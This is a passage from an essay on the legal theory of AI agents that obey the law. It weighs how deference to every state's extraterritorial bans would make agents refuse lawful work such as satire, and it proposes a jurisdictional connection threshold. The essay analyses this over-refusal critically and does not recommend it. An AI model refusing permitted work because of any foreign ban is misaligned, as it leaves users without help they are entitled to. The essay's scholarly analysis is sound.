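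- Industrial history: Barnett (2015), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, found little evidence of anticommons effects in industries from aircraft to information technology, and plenty of evidence that companies found ways around them, such as sharing patents.

The second result is the best evidence for the theory because, as Equitable Growth's *How patents might hold back innovation* notes, patent ownership is widely spread in the fields where patents hindered innovation. But the whole effect came from large companies' patents blocking small firms, so the cause could be a few powerful owners rather than too many owners.

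Drug researchers seem to have avoided the problem partly by ignoring patents. John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen drew on 70 interviews at companies and universities for a chapter in *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003). They found that scientists bought licenses, invented around patents, worked in countries where a patent didn't apply, or used the patented tool without permission. A law-deferring agent would refuse to infringe, and it couldn't escape a worldwide ban by working somewhere else, so the history of patents is less reassuring about such agents than about people.

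### Why permission holders hurt themselves

In *Symmetric Tragedies*, the economists Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modeled an anticommons as a village parking lot. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver needs one of each to park.

In the simplest version of the model, the permits cost nothing to issue. If P is the total price of all the permits a user needs, the amount of use is

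Q = 1 − P

There are n permit holders, and each sets a price p to earn as much as possible from p × Q. If a holder raises the price slightly, it earns more from every remaining user but loses some users. The gain and the loss balance when p = Q. Since every holder reasons this way, P = nQ, and putting this into the first equation gives

- Use: 1/(n + 1)
- Total price: n/(n + 1)
- Total revenue: n/(n + 1)²

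| Permit holders | Total price | Use | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 193 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The veto holders themselves lose by setting their prices separately. Ten holders would earn 0.025 each if they agreed on a total price of 0.50, but they earn about 0.008 each when each sets its own. A holder that raises its price also drives users away from the other nine, and it has no reason to care about their losses.

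This model would fit states that used their bans to raise money. Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations forbade agents anywhere in the world to book a hotel room without its permit, and charged $1 for each permit. A traveler might pay $1 but not $193, so the states would collect very little and the hotels would lose guests.

The model understates the harm in one respect. In Buchanan and Yoon's example, the best level of use is 0.50 because parking lots get crowded, and a single owner would choose that level. Cartoons on websites don't crowd each other out, so even a single state that charged for permission would prevent harmless publications.

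### Bans that are not for sale

Most states that ban something want people to stop doing it, not to buy a permit. The distant state in the cartoon case, for example, doesn't want a share of the satirist's income. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials who issue permits may have aims other than money, and that a "genuine zealot" may refuse any payment.

A pure veto needs a different calculation. As an illustration, suppose that each of the UN's 193 member states independently has a 1 percent chance of banning a given act, and that an agent obeys all of them. The chance that no state bans the act is

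0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14

So the agent could do the act only about 14 percent of the time. If only five states' laws were eligible to apply, it could do the act about 95 percent of the time. The difference grows when a task has several steps. If a task takes three acts, each with its own independent chance of a ban, the agent could finish about 0.3 percent of the time with 193 eligible states and 86 percent of the time with five.

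These numbers are correct only if states choose their bans independently, but real bans are correlated, like the blasphemy laws that protect the same few religions. India and Pakistan, for example, inherited the same colonial penal code, and many governments copy their neighbors' laws or belong to the same treaties. If the 193 states fell into 20 groups whose members always banned the same things, there would be only 20 independent decisions, and the chance that no state banned the act would be 82 percent.

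An average of 1 percent also hides large differences between acts. Hardly any state bans booking a dentist's appointment, while dozens have laws that could cover a religious cartoon. Suppose no state bans 90 percent of acts, and each state has a 10 percent chance of banning each of the others. The average is still 1 percent, but the agent can now do 90 percent of acts and practically none of the rest. This is probably closer to what would happen. Agents would still do most office work, and users would notice the vetoes mainly when they wanted help with religion, politics, sex, history or other subjects governments disagree about.

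The finding that veto holders hurt themselves doesn't carry over directly either. A toll collector loses customers when another collector appears, but the distant state loses nothing when a second state bans the same cartoon, because this only makes its own ban unnecessary.

States can still hurt each other as users of agents, since their citizens have things to publish, buy and sell that other states prohibit. Let G be what a state gains from its own worldwide ban and L what it loses from each other state's ban. If all 193 states pass one, each ends up with

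G − 192L

With G = 10 and L = 0.1, this is −9.2, so every state would be better off if none had legislated. But a state that repealed its own ban would lose 10 and still face the other 192, so no state has a reason to go first. Governments that don't care what their citizens can publish lose almost nothing from other states' bans (their L is close to zero), so they may be the hardest to bring into an agreement.

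### How states could give up their vetoes

If everyone loses, we might expect the states to make a deal, as patent owners often do. The American aircraft industry pooled its patents in 1917, under pressure from a government that needed planes for the First World War. According to Barnett, small groups of patent owners tend to make such deals directly, while intermediaries organize deals among larger groups.

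States would find it harder than patent owners to reach deals. A patent owner usually wants money and loses the patent after about 20 years, while a statute can last indefinitely and its supporters may think that selling exemptions to a blasphemy law is sinful. The 193 states also form 18,528 pairs, so one-to-one deals would be impractical and the states would need a general treaty. The last few to sign could demand large concessions, because agents would keep refusing to do what those states' laws forbid until they signed.

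But states have negotiated away vetoes before. Buchanan and Yoon begin their article with Adam Smith's remark that the Danube was far less useful to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary than it would have been to a single owner of the whole river. In 1856, eighty years after Smith wrote this, the Treaty of Paris prohibited tolls charged solely for sailing on the Danube. The states kept their riverbanks, ports and laws on land, but gave up a power that each could use against all the others.

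Territorial limits do much the same for agents without a treaty, since a developer, or a government that regulates developers, can adopt them alone. Some acts will still involve several countries. The purchase of the photograph involved four, and if each had a 1 percent chance of banning it, the agent could make the purchase 96 percent of the time. Most of the improvement comes from reducing the number of eligible states, whatever rule a developer or court uses.

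### Vetoes worth keeping

Sawers makes the more basic criticism that the theory's notion of "underuse" is a value judgment. Scholars call a situation an anticommons when many people hold vetoes over an activity and the scholars think there should be more of it. The distant state could reply that there should be no religious satire, so its veto causes no underuse.

If an agent refuses to help someone make nerve gas because 150 states prohibit it, most people would say that nobody needs to break the deadlock. Buchanan and Yoon similarly accept that environmental agencies with veto power have stopped some harmful projects as well as useful ones.

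Overlapping vetoes are valuable here because one state's law can cover a gap in another's. Suppose a chemist invents a new poison, and each state's list of banned substances has a 20 percent chance of missing it. An agent that checked one list would help make the poison one time in five, but an agent that checked five independent lists would help only about once in 3,000 times. The cartoon is suppressed for the same reason, since any one state can stop it. Such a rule produces many wrongful refusals and few wrongful permissions, which makes sense for nerve gas but not for satire.

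Foreign vetoes would usually not be needed to stop an agent from helping to make chemical weapons, because its user's own law would already forbid it. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to prohibit these weapons in their own territory and to apply their criminal law to their own citizens abroad. Foreign law would matter most when the user's own government was the problem, for instance if it exempted its army from the ban and then told an agent to help. That is a real advantage, though a developer could get the same result by forbidding its agents to help anyone make chemical weapons.

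Counting the states that share a ban would not reliably separate good vetoes from bad ones. Suppose an agent could ignore any ban that fewer than 50 states shared. This would exclude most eccentric laws. But Humanists International counts at least 89 countries with blasphemy laws, so the agent would still have to obey a general ban on blasphemy, even though those countries disagree about what blasphemy is. The agent could also ignore a new and useful law, such as the first ban on some dangerous technology, until 49 other states copied it.

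### Would bad rules ever disappear?

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, such as a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner. His main prediction is that policy changes less when there are more veto players and when they disagree more.

Suppose a tax rate is 8 percent and two coalition partners must agree on any change. One wants 3 percent and the other wants 6 percent, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. Both would accept any new rate between 4 and 8 percent. Adding a third partner who wants 7 percent narrows this range to between 6 and 8, and adding one who wants 9 percent instead makes any change impossible. But adding a partner who wants 5 percent to the original two makes no difference, because that partner would accept everything they both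 accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. For the same reason, a tenth state with the same blasphemy law as nine others barely affects an agent.

His prediction applies to good and bad rules alike. A legislature with many veto players is slow to pass a foolish law and slow to repeal one. With obedient agents, the vetoes would make only repeal harder. Any state could add a worldwide ban, even a foolish one, without another state's agreement, but lifting it would require a repeal by every state that had it.

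Suppose 20 states share a bad rule and each has an independent 5 percent chance of repealing it in any year. A single state would have a 40 percent chance of repealing it within ten years. The chance that all 20 would do so is about one in 85 million within ten years and only about 20 percent within 50. In practice, repeals are correlated, so a change in world opinion could bring many of them at once. But the first state to repeal would see no change in what agents did, because they would still obey the other 19 states' rules, so reformers there would have little to show for their work.

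Tsebelis's theory also suggests that new bans would often come from states where few people can block them. A ruler who faces no independent parliament or court can pass a worldwide ban in a day, while a democracy with two chambers and a constitutional court may debate one for years. If agents gave every state's law equal force, the states that legislate fastest would have the most influence.

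## Requiring a real connection between the state and the conduct

Fast-moving legislatures would gain much less influence over agents if an agent treated a state's law as applicable only when that state had a real link to what the agent was doing. Adopting this rule, called a connection threshold, means rejecting premise 2 of the critic's argument, that a law applies wherever its text says it does. Developers could draw on a century of debate among international lawyers about when one state may legislate for people in another. Those lawyers agree on the easy cases but not on how much connection is enough.

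### Six grounds for legislating abroad

Most modern lists of the grounds for prescriptive jurisdiction follow a draft treaty on criminal jurisdiction that researchers at Harvard published in 1935.

| Ground | What a state may govern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct at least partly inside the state | In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the EU's court applied EU competition law to foreign producers that agreed on prices elsewhere and charged them in Europe |
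| Effects | Conduct abroad with substantial consequences inside the state | In *Alcoa* (1945), an American court applied antitrust law to a foreign cartel that limited aluminum imports |
| Nationality | What the state's citizens do anywhere | The 1984 Convention against Torture requires its members to cover torture by their own nationals |
| Passive personality | Crimes abroad against the state's citizens | A 1986 US statute covers terrorists who kill Americans abroad |
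| Protection | Threats from abroad to the state's security or basic functions | US law punishes people who counterfeit dollars in other countries |
| Universality | A few crimes that every state may punish | The 1949 Geneva Conventions require members to search for people accused of grave war crimes, whatever their nationality |

In the cartoon case, the distant state can't rely on territory or nationality, because the user is a Canadian in Canada. Passive personality requires a victim who is a citizen of the state. States mostly use it for terrorism and other serious violence, and seeing an offensive drawing is very different from being attacked.

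Universality doesn't help the distant state either. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes influential summaries of American law called restatements. Its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) gives piracy, the slave trade, hijacking, genocide and war crimes as examples of universal crimes, and adds "perhaps certain acts of terrorism". Dozens of countries punish blasphemy, but they have never agreed that every state may punish it everywhere. The distant state can then rely only on the effects and protective principles, both of which can be stretched far enough to cause problems.

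### Does international law permit whatever it doesn't forbid?

A government could also argue that it needs none of these grounds, because states may do anything that international law doesn't prohibit. Its best authority is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule that allowed it to try him, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule prohibited it.

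The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges split evenly, so the president's vote decided the case. The court wrote that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people and acts abroad. On a broad reading, the distant state may ban satire in Canada unless Canada can point to a rule against it.

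The majority didn't need such a broad principle. They treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of the country whose flag it flies, so the deaths on the *Boz-Kourt* had in effect happened in Turkey. On this narrower reading, *Lotus* is an ordinary case about effects. Serdy (2026) similarly distinguishes the famous principle from the rule that both ships' flag states have jurisdiction over a collision. States later changed the collision rule by treaty, so normally only the flag state of the officer's ship or the officer's own country may prosecute.

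Loder, one of the dissenting judges, went much further than the narrow reading. He thought that a state's criminal law could never cover a foreigner's offense on foreign territory. This view would rule out the ban on satire, but it would also prevent the United States from punishing foreigners who counterfeit dollars abroad.

Lawyers still disagree about how much of the broad principle survives. In a 2002 case about a Belgian arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister, three judges of the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2002) called the passage on discretion "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and thought that later developments had significantly overtaken it. In the same case, *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert* still applied a "Lotus test" and found that international law did not prohibit universal jurisdiction over war crimes. Many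 states also invoked the principle in the court's proceedings on Kosovo's declaration of independence, according to *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?* (2011). Serdy reports that the judgment now meets "near-universal disapproval", but he thinks many critics attack propositions it doesn't contain.

Even the broad reading supports premise 2 less than it seems to. If the distant state may ban satire everywhere, its courts may convict the Canadian user when he visits, but it doesn't follow that Canada, or an agent working for someone in Canada, has to treat the ban as binding. Turkish police arrested Demons in Constantinople, on Turkey's own territory, and the same judgment held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory without permission.

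The permissive rule about lawmaking was tolerable because states could not enforce their laws abroad. An AI agent that defers to the law removes that protection because it complies without enforcement, so the permissive rule would burden foreigners much more now than it did in 1927.

### From balancing interests to a genuine connection

The Third Restatement set out two limits on broad laws. Section 402 requires a state to have one of the accepted grounds for regulating. Even with such a ground, section 403 bars the state from regulating a person or activity connected with another state if doing so would be unreasonable. It lists eight factors for judging this, including the activity's link to the state's territory, the importance of the rule to the state, how widely other states accept such rules, people's justified expectations and the likelihood of a conflict with another state's law.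 When two states could both reasonably regulate something but their laws conflict, each should weigh both states' interests and defer if the other's is clearly greater.

Suppose the distant state satisfies the first step because a few of its residents saw the cartoon. It can argue that the ban is very important to it and that many other states punish blasphemy. But the user drew the cartoon in Canada and expected Canadian law to govern it. Canada also has a strong interest in what Canadians may publish, and the ban conflicts with its protection of free expression. A fair judge would probably find the ban unreasonable as applied to the user, but a judge in the distant state might give the religious interest so much weight that nothing could outweigh it.

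The Fourth Restatement, from 2018, dropped this balancing as a rule of international law. Its section 407 permits a state to legislate if it has a "genuine connection" to whatever it wants to regulate. States usually show this connection through one of the accepted grounds. Dodge (2018), who helped write the new text, explains the change in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)*. Customary international law consists of what states do out of a sense of legal obligation, and the drafters found that states don't balance interests case by case out of such a sense.

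Courts may still limit a law's reach out of comity, the respect that states show one another without a legal duty to do so. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) notes that states often limit their own jurisdiction more than international law requires. American courts, for example, may read a statute narrowly to avoid unreasonable interference with another country. But comity is up to the state that makes the law, and the legislature in the cartoon case has already shown no restraint, so an agent can't rely on that state's courts to limit the law.

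Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, agrees that the evidence for balancing as customary law is thin. He found only two supporting decisions, a 1982 German merger decision and the US Supreme Court's 2004 judgment in *Empagran*. He thinks reasonableness may still follow from general principles, such as the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs. Dodge (2021) replied that the Fourth Restatement has not abandoned reasonableness, although its genuine-connection test works differently from balancing.

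The newer test still requires someone to decide which connections are genuine, so it's harder to apply than it looks. Ryngaert doubts, for instance, that a bank has a real territorial link to the United States merely because it clears a dollar payment through an American bank. Whether that link is genuine matters for any agent that pays people in dollars. It's hard to decide without considering how much the United States needs to regulate the payment and how much the payment matters to other countries, which brings back much of the balancing.

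### Svantesson's three conditions

Svantesson (2015), in *A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction*, proposes replacing the Harvard list. He regards territory, nationality and the rest as shortcuts for deeper ideas that lawyers have mistaken for the ideas themselves. Unless international law obliges a state to act, he would let it exercise jurisdiction only if it meets three conditions:

- Substantial connection: The state has a substantial connection to the matter.
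- Legitimate interest: The state has a legitimate interest in the matter.
- Balance: Exercising jurisdiction is reasonable once the state's interests are weighed against other interests.

Svantesson's example is the US government's attempt to obtain emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The government argued that the search was territorial because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from the United States, while Microsoft argued that it was extraterritorial because the emails were in Dublin. Both arguments were plausible, and asking where the search happened didn't settle much. Svantesson would ask how strongly each country was connected to the matter and what interest it had.

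Ryngaert, in a reply, asked whether this was an old idea restated. Much of it is, since a substantial connection is close to a genuine one and the third condition resembles section 403. The second condition, which requires the state's interest to match its connection, is the most useful addition for agents because it would exclude many accidental connections. For example, a state may be connected to a website because a hosting company put a server there, but this gives the state little reason to control jokes on the site.

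The word "legitimate" is risky, though, because the distant state will say that protecting religion is a legitimate interest. Evaluating that claim means judging the content of the state's law, which is a separate test. A threshold can avoid much of that dispute if it requires only that the connection give the state a reason to regulate this particular act.

### A rule for agents

An agent could apply these ideas in four steps:

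1. Start with the laws of the places where the user is and where the company offering the agent is based.
2. Add another state's law only if part of the act happens there, the user aims it at people there, or it will foreseeably cause direct and substantial harm there to someone's body, property, money or privacy. Apply that law only to the part of the task connected with the state.
3. Count citizenship, threats to a state's security and universal crimes only for a short published list of offenses, such as torture, spying, counterfeiting and war crimes.
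4. If an added law forbids something that the user's own country protects, follow the state with the clearly greater interest. If neither interest is clearly greater, stop and ask a person.

This rule handles fraud better than one based on market size. If a user in Canada tells the agent to sell worthless investments to pensioners in a small country, that country's law counts because the pensioners will lose money, even if the agent's developer earns nothing there. In the photograph example, French law counts for the privacy of the woman in the picture and Brazilian law counts for the sale, but neither counts for the rest of the Canadian's article.

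The fourth step treats a right to do something as an interest worth protecting, which courts don't always do. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct Britain regulated and allowed. As Ryngaert notes, the Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws. British law didn't require the reinsurers to do what American law prohibited, so they could obey both, just as Google could obey the Canadian order in *Equustek*. That reasoning would leave satire unprotected, because no law requires anyone to publish it.

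### Effects or targeting?

The second step combines two tests that courts have developed separately: an effects test, based on the conduct's consequences in a state, and a targeting test, based on whether someone aimed the conduct at that state.

*Alcoa* made the effects test famous. A Canadian aluminum company and several European producers had agreed in Switzerland to limit how much aluminum they produced, including aluminum for sale to the United States. Judge Learned Hand held that American antitrust law covered foreign agreements that were intended to affect imports and did affect them. The breadth of this test annoyed other governments, and in 1982 Congress required most foreign conduct to have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce before antitrust law applied.

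In *Empagran*, companies had fixed vitamin prices around the world, and buyers outside the United States sued in an American court. The Supreme Court rejected claims based on foreign harm that was independent of the harm in the United States, because it worried about interfering with other countries' power to regulate their own markets. The same limit would be valuable for agents. Even if the cartoon had a serious effect in the distant state, that state could claim to regulate only the effect there and would gain no authority over readers in Brazil.

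The EU's *Intel* ruling (2017) shows how even a careful test can be applied broadly. Intel, the American chipmaker, had made agreements with the Chinese computer company Lenovo to keep a rival's chips out of some laptops. Intel argued that the agreements had no substantial effect in Europe. The EU's court required a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect, but it held that regulators could consider Intel's strategy as a whole and that probable effects were enough. Considering the conduct as a whole makes sense when a company excludes a competitor through many small deals. But a state that applied the same approach to speech could add up millions of unrelated posts and call the total a substantial effect.

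The leading targeting case, *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), arose from two holiday disputes. An Austrian, Peter Pammer, booked a voyage on a freighter through a German company's website and found the ship didn't match the description. A German guest found an Austrian hotel online, stayed there and left without paying. Under EU rules, consumers could insist that their home courts hear the case if the business had directed its activities to their country. The EU's court held that judges should look for signs that the business intended to deal with customers in that country, and that a website people there can open isn't enough. Such signs include foreign languages or currencies, international phone codes, travel directions from abroad and payments to search engines to reach people there.

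That case is only an analogy, because it decided which courts could hear a consumer's claim, not which state could regulate speech. It is still helpful for agents, because an agent that writes a page and buys the advertising usually has information about the page's language, currency and intended audience, but may have none about the effects the page will have.

The table shows whether the distant state's ban would apply to the cartoon under each test. In the first row, the state has no link to the cartoon and its residents can't open the site. Each later row changes one fact.

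| Facts | Any effect counts | Only direct, substantial and foreseeable effects count | Targeting counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Perhaps, if people hear about the cartoon and take offense | No | No |
| People there can read the site | Yes | Unclear, because it depends on whether offense is an effect | No |
| The user advertises it there | Yes | More likely, because the user can foresee local readers | Yes, at least for the advertisements |
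| The user is the state's citizen but lives in Canada | Same as with no link | No | No, but the state can rely on nationality |

A German case is a real example of the second row. Fredrick Töben, an Australian, published Holocaust denial on an Australian website, and German police arrested him when he visited in 1999. The next year, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German law covered the website because people in Germany could read it and it was capable of disturbing the peace there. German courts later took a narrower view of similar material posted abroad, and in 2021 Germany extended its law mainly to authors who are German or live in Germany. A state that gives up a loose effects test can therefore still reach some of the same conduct through the author's nationality or residence.

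Advertising is the easiest change to assess, since the agent can refuse to buy the advertisements and still publish the page. Translating the page might also count under a strict version of the targeting test. But many languages are spoken in more than one country, and emigrants read them elsewhere. An Arabic-language cartoon could be meant for readers in Montreal, so language should count as evidence of targeting but shouldn't be enough to prove it.

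Citizenship is the hardest case. A state clearly may regulate its citizens abroad to some extent, and section 407 of the Fourth Restatement treats active personality (jurisdiction based on the offender's nationality) as a usual form of genuine connection. If nationality were enough, a refugee in Toronto would have less freedom of speech with an agent than his Canadian neighbor because of the state he fled. Some states also make citizenship very difficult to renounce. Section 403 or Svantesson's third condition would give weight to his life in Canada, but the result would be uncertain. The four-step rule avoids the problem by leaving speech off the list of offenses for which citizenship counts, so the agent also doesn't have to check a user's citizenship before drawing something.

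### Ways around the threshold

A threshold that counted every effect would exclude almost nothing, because people almost anywhere can open a website and an agent's work may involve servers, suppliers and customers in a dozen countries. The four-step rule therefore counts only direct harms, such as losing money or having someone publish intimate images of you. It excludes being upset by a drawing on a site you chose to visit, and a riot that local people start after hearing about the drawing. This distinction is partly a moral judgment, even though the rule is supposed to test connection, and the distant state will reject it. But without such a judgment, any government could claim jurisdiction over foreigners whose conduct its citizens disapproved of.

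A government can also claim jurisdiction under the protective principle by calling satire a threat to national security. China's defenders use this argument for Article 38 of the Hong Kong security law, and Thailand classifies insults to the monarchy as security offenses. Svantesson's proposal is weak against this argument because he considers the protective principle the "clearest expression" of a focus on connection and interest.

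The 1935 Harvard draft had a better safeguard. It let a state punish foreigners for acts abroad against its security, unless the law of the place where they acted guaranteed the liberty they were exercising. This would protect the Canadian's cartoon but still let the United States punish a counterfeiter, because no country guarantees a right to print fake dollars. An agent could apply the same exception. But a hostile government could shelter its hackers by declaring hacking a constitutional right, so a developer might want to keep spying, computer attacks and planned violence on the list whatever the local law says.

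States can also create connections themselves by requiring companies to appoint local representatives, giving people citizenship they didn't ask for, or claiming authority over every page that uses the country's internet domain. In 2010 Libya's domain registry shut down vb.ly, an American link-shortening service, because it considered the site's content illegal under Libyan law. The owner had chosen a Libyan address because ".ly" looked good in English. Libya's control over its domain was a real connection, but it would have been a poor reason to regulate everything the owner published elsewhere.

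The second step deals with most such cases by requiring the state to have a connection to the act itself. An office in Istanbul connects Turkey to that office's sales, not to a Canadian's website. But the rule can't stop a government from threatening the people who work in the office. A developer who gives in to a threat may change the agent's instructions even if the state has no connection to the act.

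Powerful states could meet a connection requirement more easily because they already have connections to much of what happens online. *Jurisdiction Unbound* observes that the present system lets powerful countries set rules for others. This may help solve shared problems, but it weakens the protection of other states' sovereignty. Requiring a real connection wouldn't correct this imbalance. American companies supply many agents, so American law would govern those agents nearly everywhere, while a small state would usually have to show harm to someone within its borders.

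### Can software balance interests?

Balancing gives uncertain answers even when experienced judges do it. The justices in *Hartford Fire* heard full arguments and still divided 5–4 over whether British interests should limit American law. An agent may have only a few seconds to decide and know only what the user has told it. Its developer also has a commercial reason to prefer whichever answer pleases customers.

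Svantesson admits that his conditions are general and vague, but replies that territory is vague too, as the dispute over Microsoft's emails showed. He guesses that his approach will matter only in "the odd 5%" of cases. If that figure held for agents, a company whose agents performed a million cross-border tasks a day would have 50,000 difficult cases a day, far more than its lawyers could review.

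The better reply is that a developer or regulator can do most of the balancing in advance. For example, it can decide once that a payment counts as connected to the payer's and the recipient's countries, publish the decision, and have every agent follow it. This makes the answers more predictable but somewhat less accurate in unusual cases. Agents would then have to refer only new kinds of conflict to a person.

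### Rules for states and rules for agents

Customary law on jurisdiction limits what states may do and doesn't regulate private software. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that international law doesn't bind companies, although UN principles on business and human rights guide them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that refuse to breach a designated treaty, but it addresses only agents that states deploy. So no existing rule of international law requires developers to adopt a connection threshold.

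This is correct, but it doesn't support premise 2, because international law doesn't require a Canadian to obey the distant state's statute either. Someone has to choose a rule for the agent, and "obey whatever the text covers" is as much a choice as the threshold. Canada could choose the rule by statute for agents that companies offer there. Until a legislature does so, a developer has a good reason to borrow from the law on jurisdiction, since people other than the developer made it. Dodge writes that the Fourth Restatement's sections on the accepted grounds cite the practice of more than 50 countries besides the United States, which answers some of the worry about companies imposing their own values.

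Rules about when a state may make a law have to be borrowed selectively, because permission to make a law doesn't oblige everyone to obey it. A state may be entitled to regulate its citizens abroad, but other countries' police won't help it punish them for satire. An agent that obeyed every law with a genuine connection to the conduct would do more for that state than other countries do. The connection requirement works best for ruling laws out, with further tests for those that remain.

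Like a territorial limit, a connection requirement does not restrict the laws that a state applies to its own people at home. If a teacher in the distant state asks an agent to draw the same cartoon for her neighbors, the state's connection to the conduct would satisfy any such requirement. Svantesson's third condition might help her if it weighed her interests against her own government's, but he deliberately left open whose interests count.

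## Refusing foreign law on public-policy grounds

Under the public-policy exception, a court can refuse to apply a foreign state's law that offends basic principles of the court's own legal order, even when it accepts that the state has a real connection to the case. This exception could help the refugee in Toronto whose nationality still connects him to the state he fled. A Canadian court would almost certainly refuse to enforce that state's ban on satire against him, and his agent could likewise refuse to follow it.

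Courts and legislatures resist foreign law in three ways:

- Not applying a foreign law: A court decides the dispute in front of it under some other law.
- Not enforcing a foreign judgment: A foreign court has already decided the dispute, and the winner can't use the local courts to collect.
- Penalizing people who seek a foreign judgment: Whoever lost abroad can sue the winner at home, sometimes for money.

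A state that refuses to apply a foreign law or enforce a foreign judgment leaves the other state free to act on its own territory. Imposing penalties is more aggressive because it is meant to change what foreigners do in their own courts and offices.

### How offensive a law has to be

The classic American test comes from *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918). According to Quimbee's *Loucks v. Standard Oil Co. of New York*, Everett Loucks, a New Yorker, was killed in Massachusetts by the negligence of Standard Oil's employees. Massachusetts law based damages on the company's blameworthiness, while New York law based them on the family's loss. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that New York's courts should still apply the Massachusetts law. They could refuse only if it violated "some fundamental principle of justice, some prevalent conception of good morals" or a deep-rooted tradition. LexPlug's *Loucks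 v. Standard Oil Co. Case Brief* adds that differences between the two states' laws are not enough to justify refusal.

An agent working for a Canadian could use Cardozo's test. It would still apply the French rule about publishing photographs of people, because French and Canadian law just balance privacy and expression differently. It would ignore the distant state's ban on satire, because imprisoning someone for a cartoon is hard to reconcile with the Canadian constitution's protection of free expression.

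Standard Oil also argued that the Massachusetts law was penal. Courts don't enforce other countries' criminal penalties, however reasonable they are. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court defined a penal law as one that punishes an offense against the public rather than compensates a private person. The Massachusetts damages went to the dead man's family, so Cardozo rejected the argument. Courts have treated foreign taxes much like penalties. In *Government of India v. Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let India collect tax from a company that was closing down in England.

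These rules explain why an American court could refuse to collect Ofcom's fines without finding British law outrageous. But they don't give people permission to break foreign law. In *Regazzoni v. Sethia* (1958), a merchant in Switzerland agreed to buy jute bags from an English company. Both sides intended to ship the bags from India for resale in South Africa, which Indian law prohibited because of apartheid. The House of Lords refused to enforce the contract because English courts, although they would not collect India's penalties, also would not help people who had planned to break India's law in India.

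*Regazzoni* shows that ignoring every foreign penal law is too simple a rule for agents, because an agent that followed it would help smugglers. The case doesn't support the distant state, though, because the exporters had to break Indian law in India, while the cartoonist does everything in Canada.

Courts have occasionally gone further and refused to treat a foreign decree as law at all. In *Oppenheimer v. Cattermole* (1975), Oppenheimer, a Jewish teacher who had fled Germany for England, claimed a tax exemption that required him to still be German as well as British. A Nazi decree of 1941 had stripped Jews living abroad of their nationality and property. Lord Cross thought the decree was "so grave an infringement of human rights" that English courts should refuse to recognize it as law. This famous remark was unnecessary to the result, however. Oppenheimer lost because postwar German law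 offered people in his position their nationality back if they applied, and he had never applied.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq seized ten of Kuwait Airways' planes and passed Resolution 369, which dissolved the airline and gave its property to Iraqi Airways. Kuwait Airways sued in London. In *Kuwait Airways v. Iraqi Airways* (2002), the House of Lords refused to recognize the transfer because, according to Blackstone Chambers, doing so would have been contrary to English public policy and to Britain's obligations under the UN Charter.

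The Lords could rely on more than English values, because the UN Security Council had declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void. An agent that refused only laws as widely condemned as the annexation would still have to obey many blasphemy laws, which dozens of governments defend. Cardozo's test would let it refuse more of them, but the result would depend on whose traditions the agent used.

### Libel tourism

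The best-documented public-policy fight over speech concerned English libel law. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel has to prove that the statement was false and that the writer knew this or recklessly ignored the risk. In England, the writer had to prove that the statement was true, and the claimant did not have to show fault or financial loss. Under a rule from 1849, every sale of a book was a fresh publication, so a handful of copies in England could support a claim there. The loser usually paid both sides' legal fees, which often exceeded the damages. Wealthy foreigners therefore had good reasons to sue in London, which critics called libel tourism.

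In *Funding Evil* (2003), the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld accused the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism, which he denied. Her publisher never released the book in Britain, but people there bought 23 copies online, and a chapter was available on the internet. Bin Mahfouz and two of his sons sued her in London, and she refused to take part. In 2005 the judge awarded each of the three £10,000, and legal costs brought the total to about $225,000.

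Ehrenfeld then asked a federal court in New York to declare the judgment unenforceable. American courts had refused to enforce English libel judgments in 1992 and 1997, so she would probably have won if Bin Mahfouz had tried to collect. He didn't try, but the judgment still stood, and publishers worried about her next book. In 2007 New York's highest court held that state law gave New York courts no power over Bin Mahfouz, who had done little there beyond sending her legal papers. The federal courts then dismissed her case.

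New York's legislature responded in 2008 with the Libel Terrorism Protection Act. It gave the state's courts jurisdiction over people who win foreign libel judgments against New Yorkers, and barred them from recognizing such a judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does. Other states copied it, and Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010. The vote was unanimous, according to R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*.

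Under the SPEECH Act, an American court may recognize a foreign libel judgment only if the winner proves one of two things:

- the foreign law gave speech at least as much protection as the First Amendment and the law of the American state concerned, or
- an American court applying those laws would also have found the writer liable.

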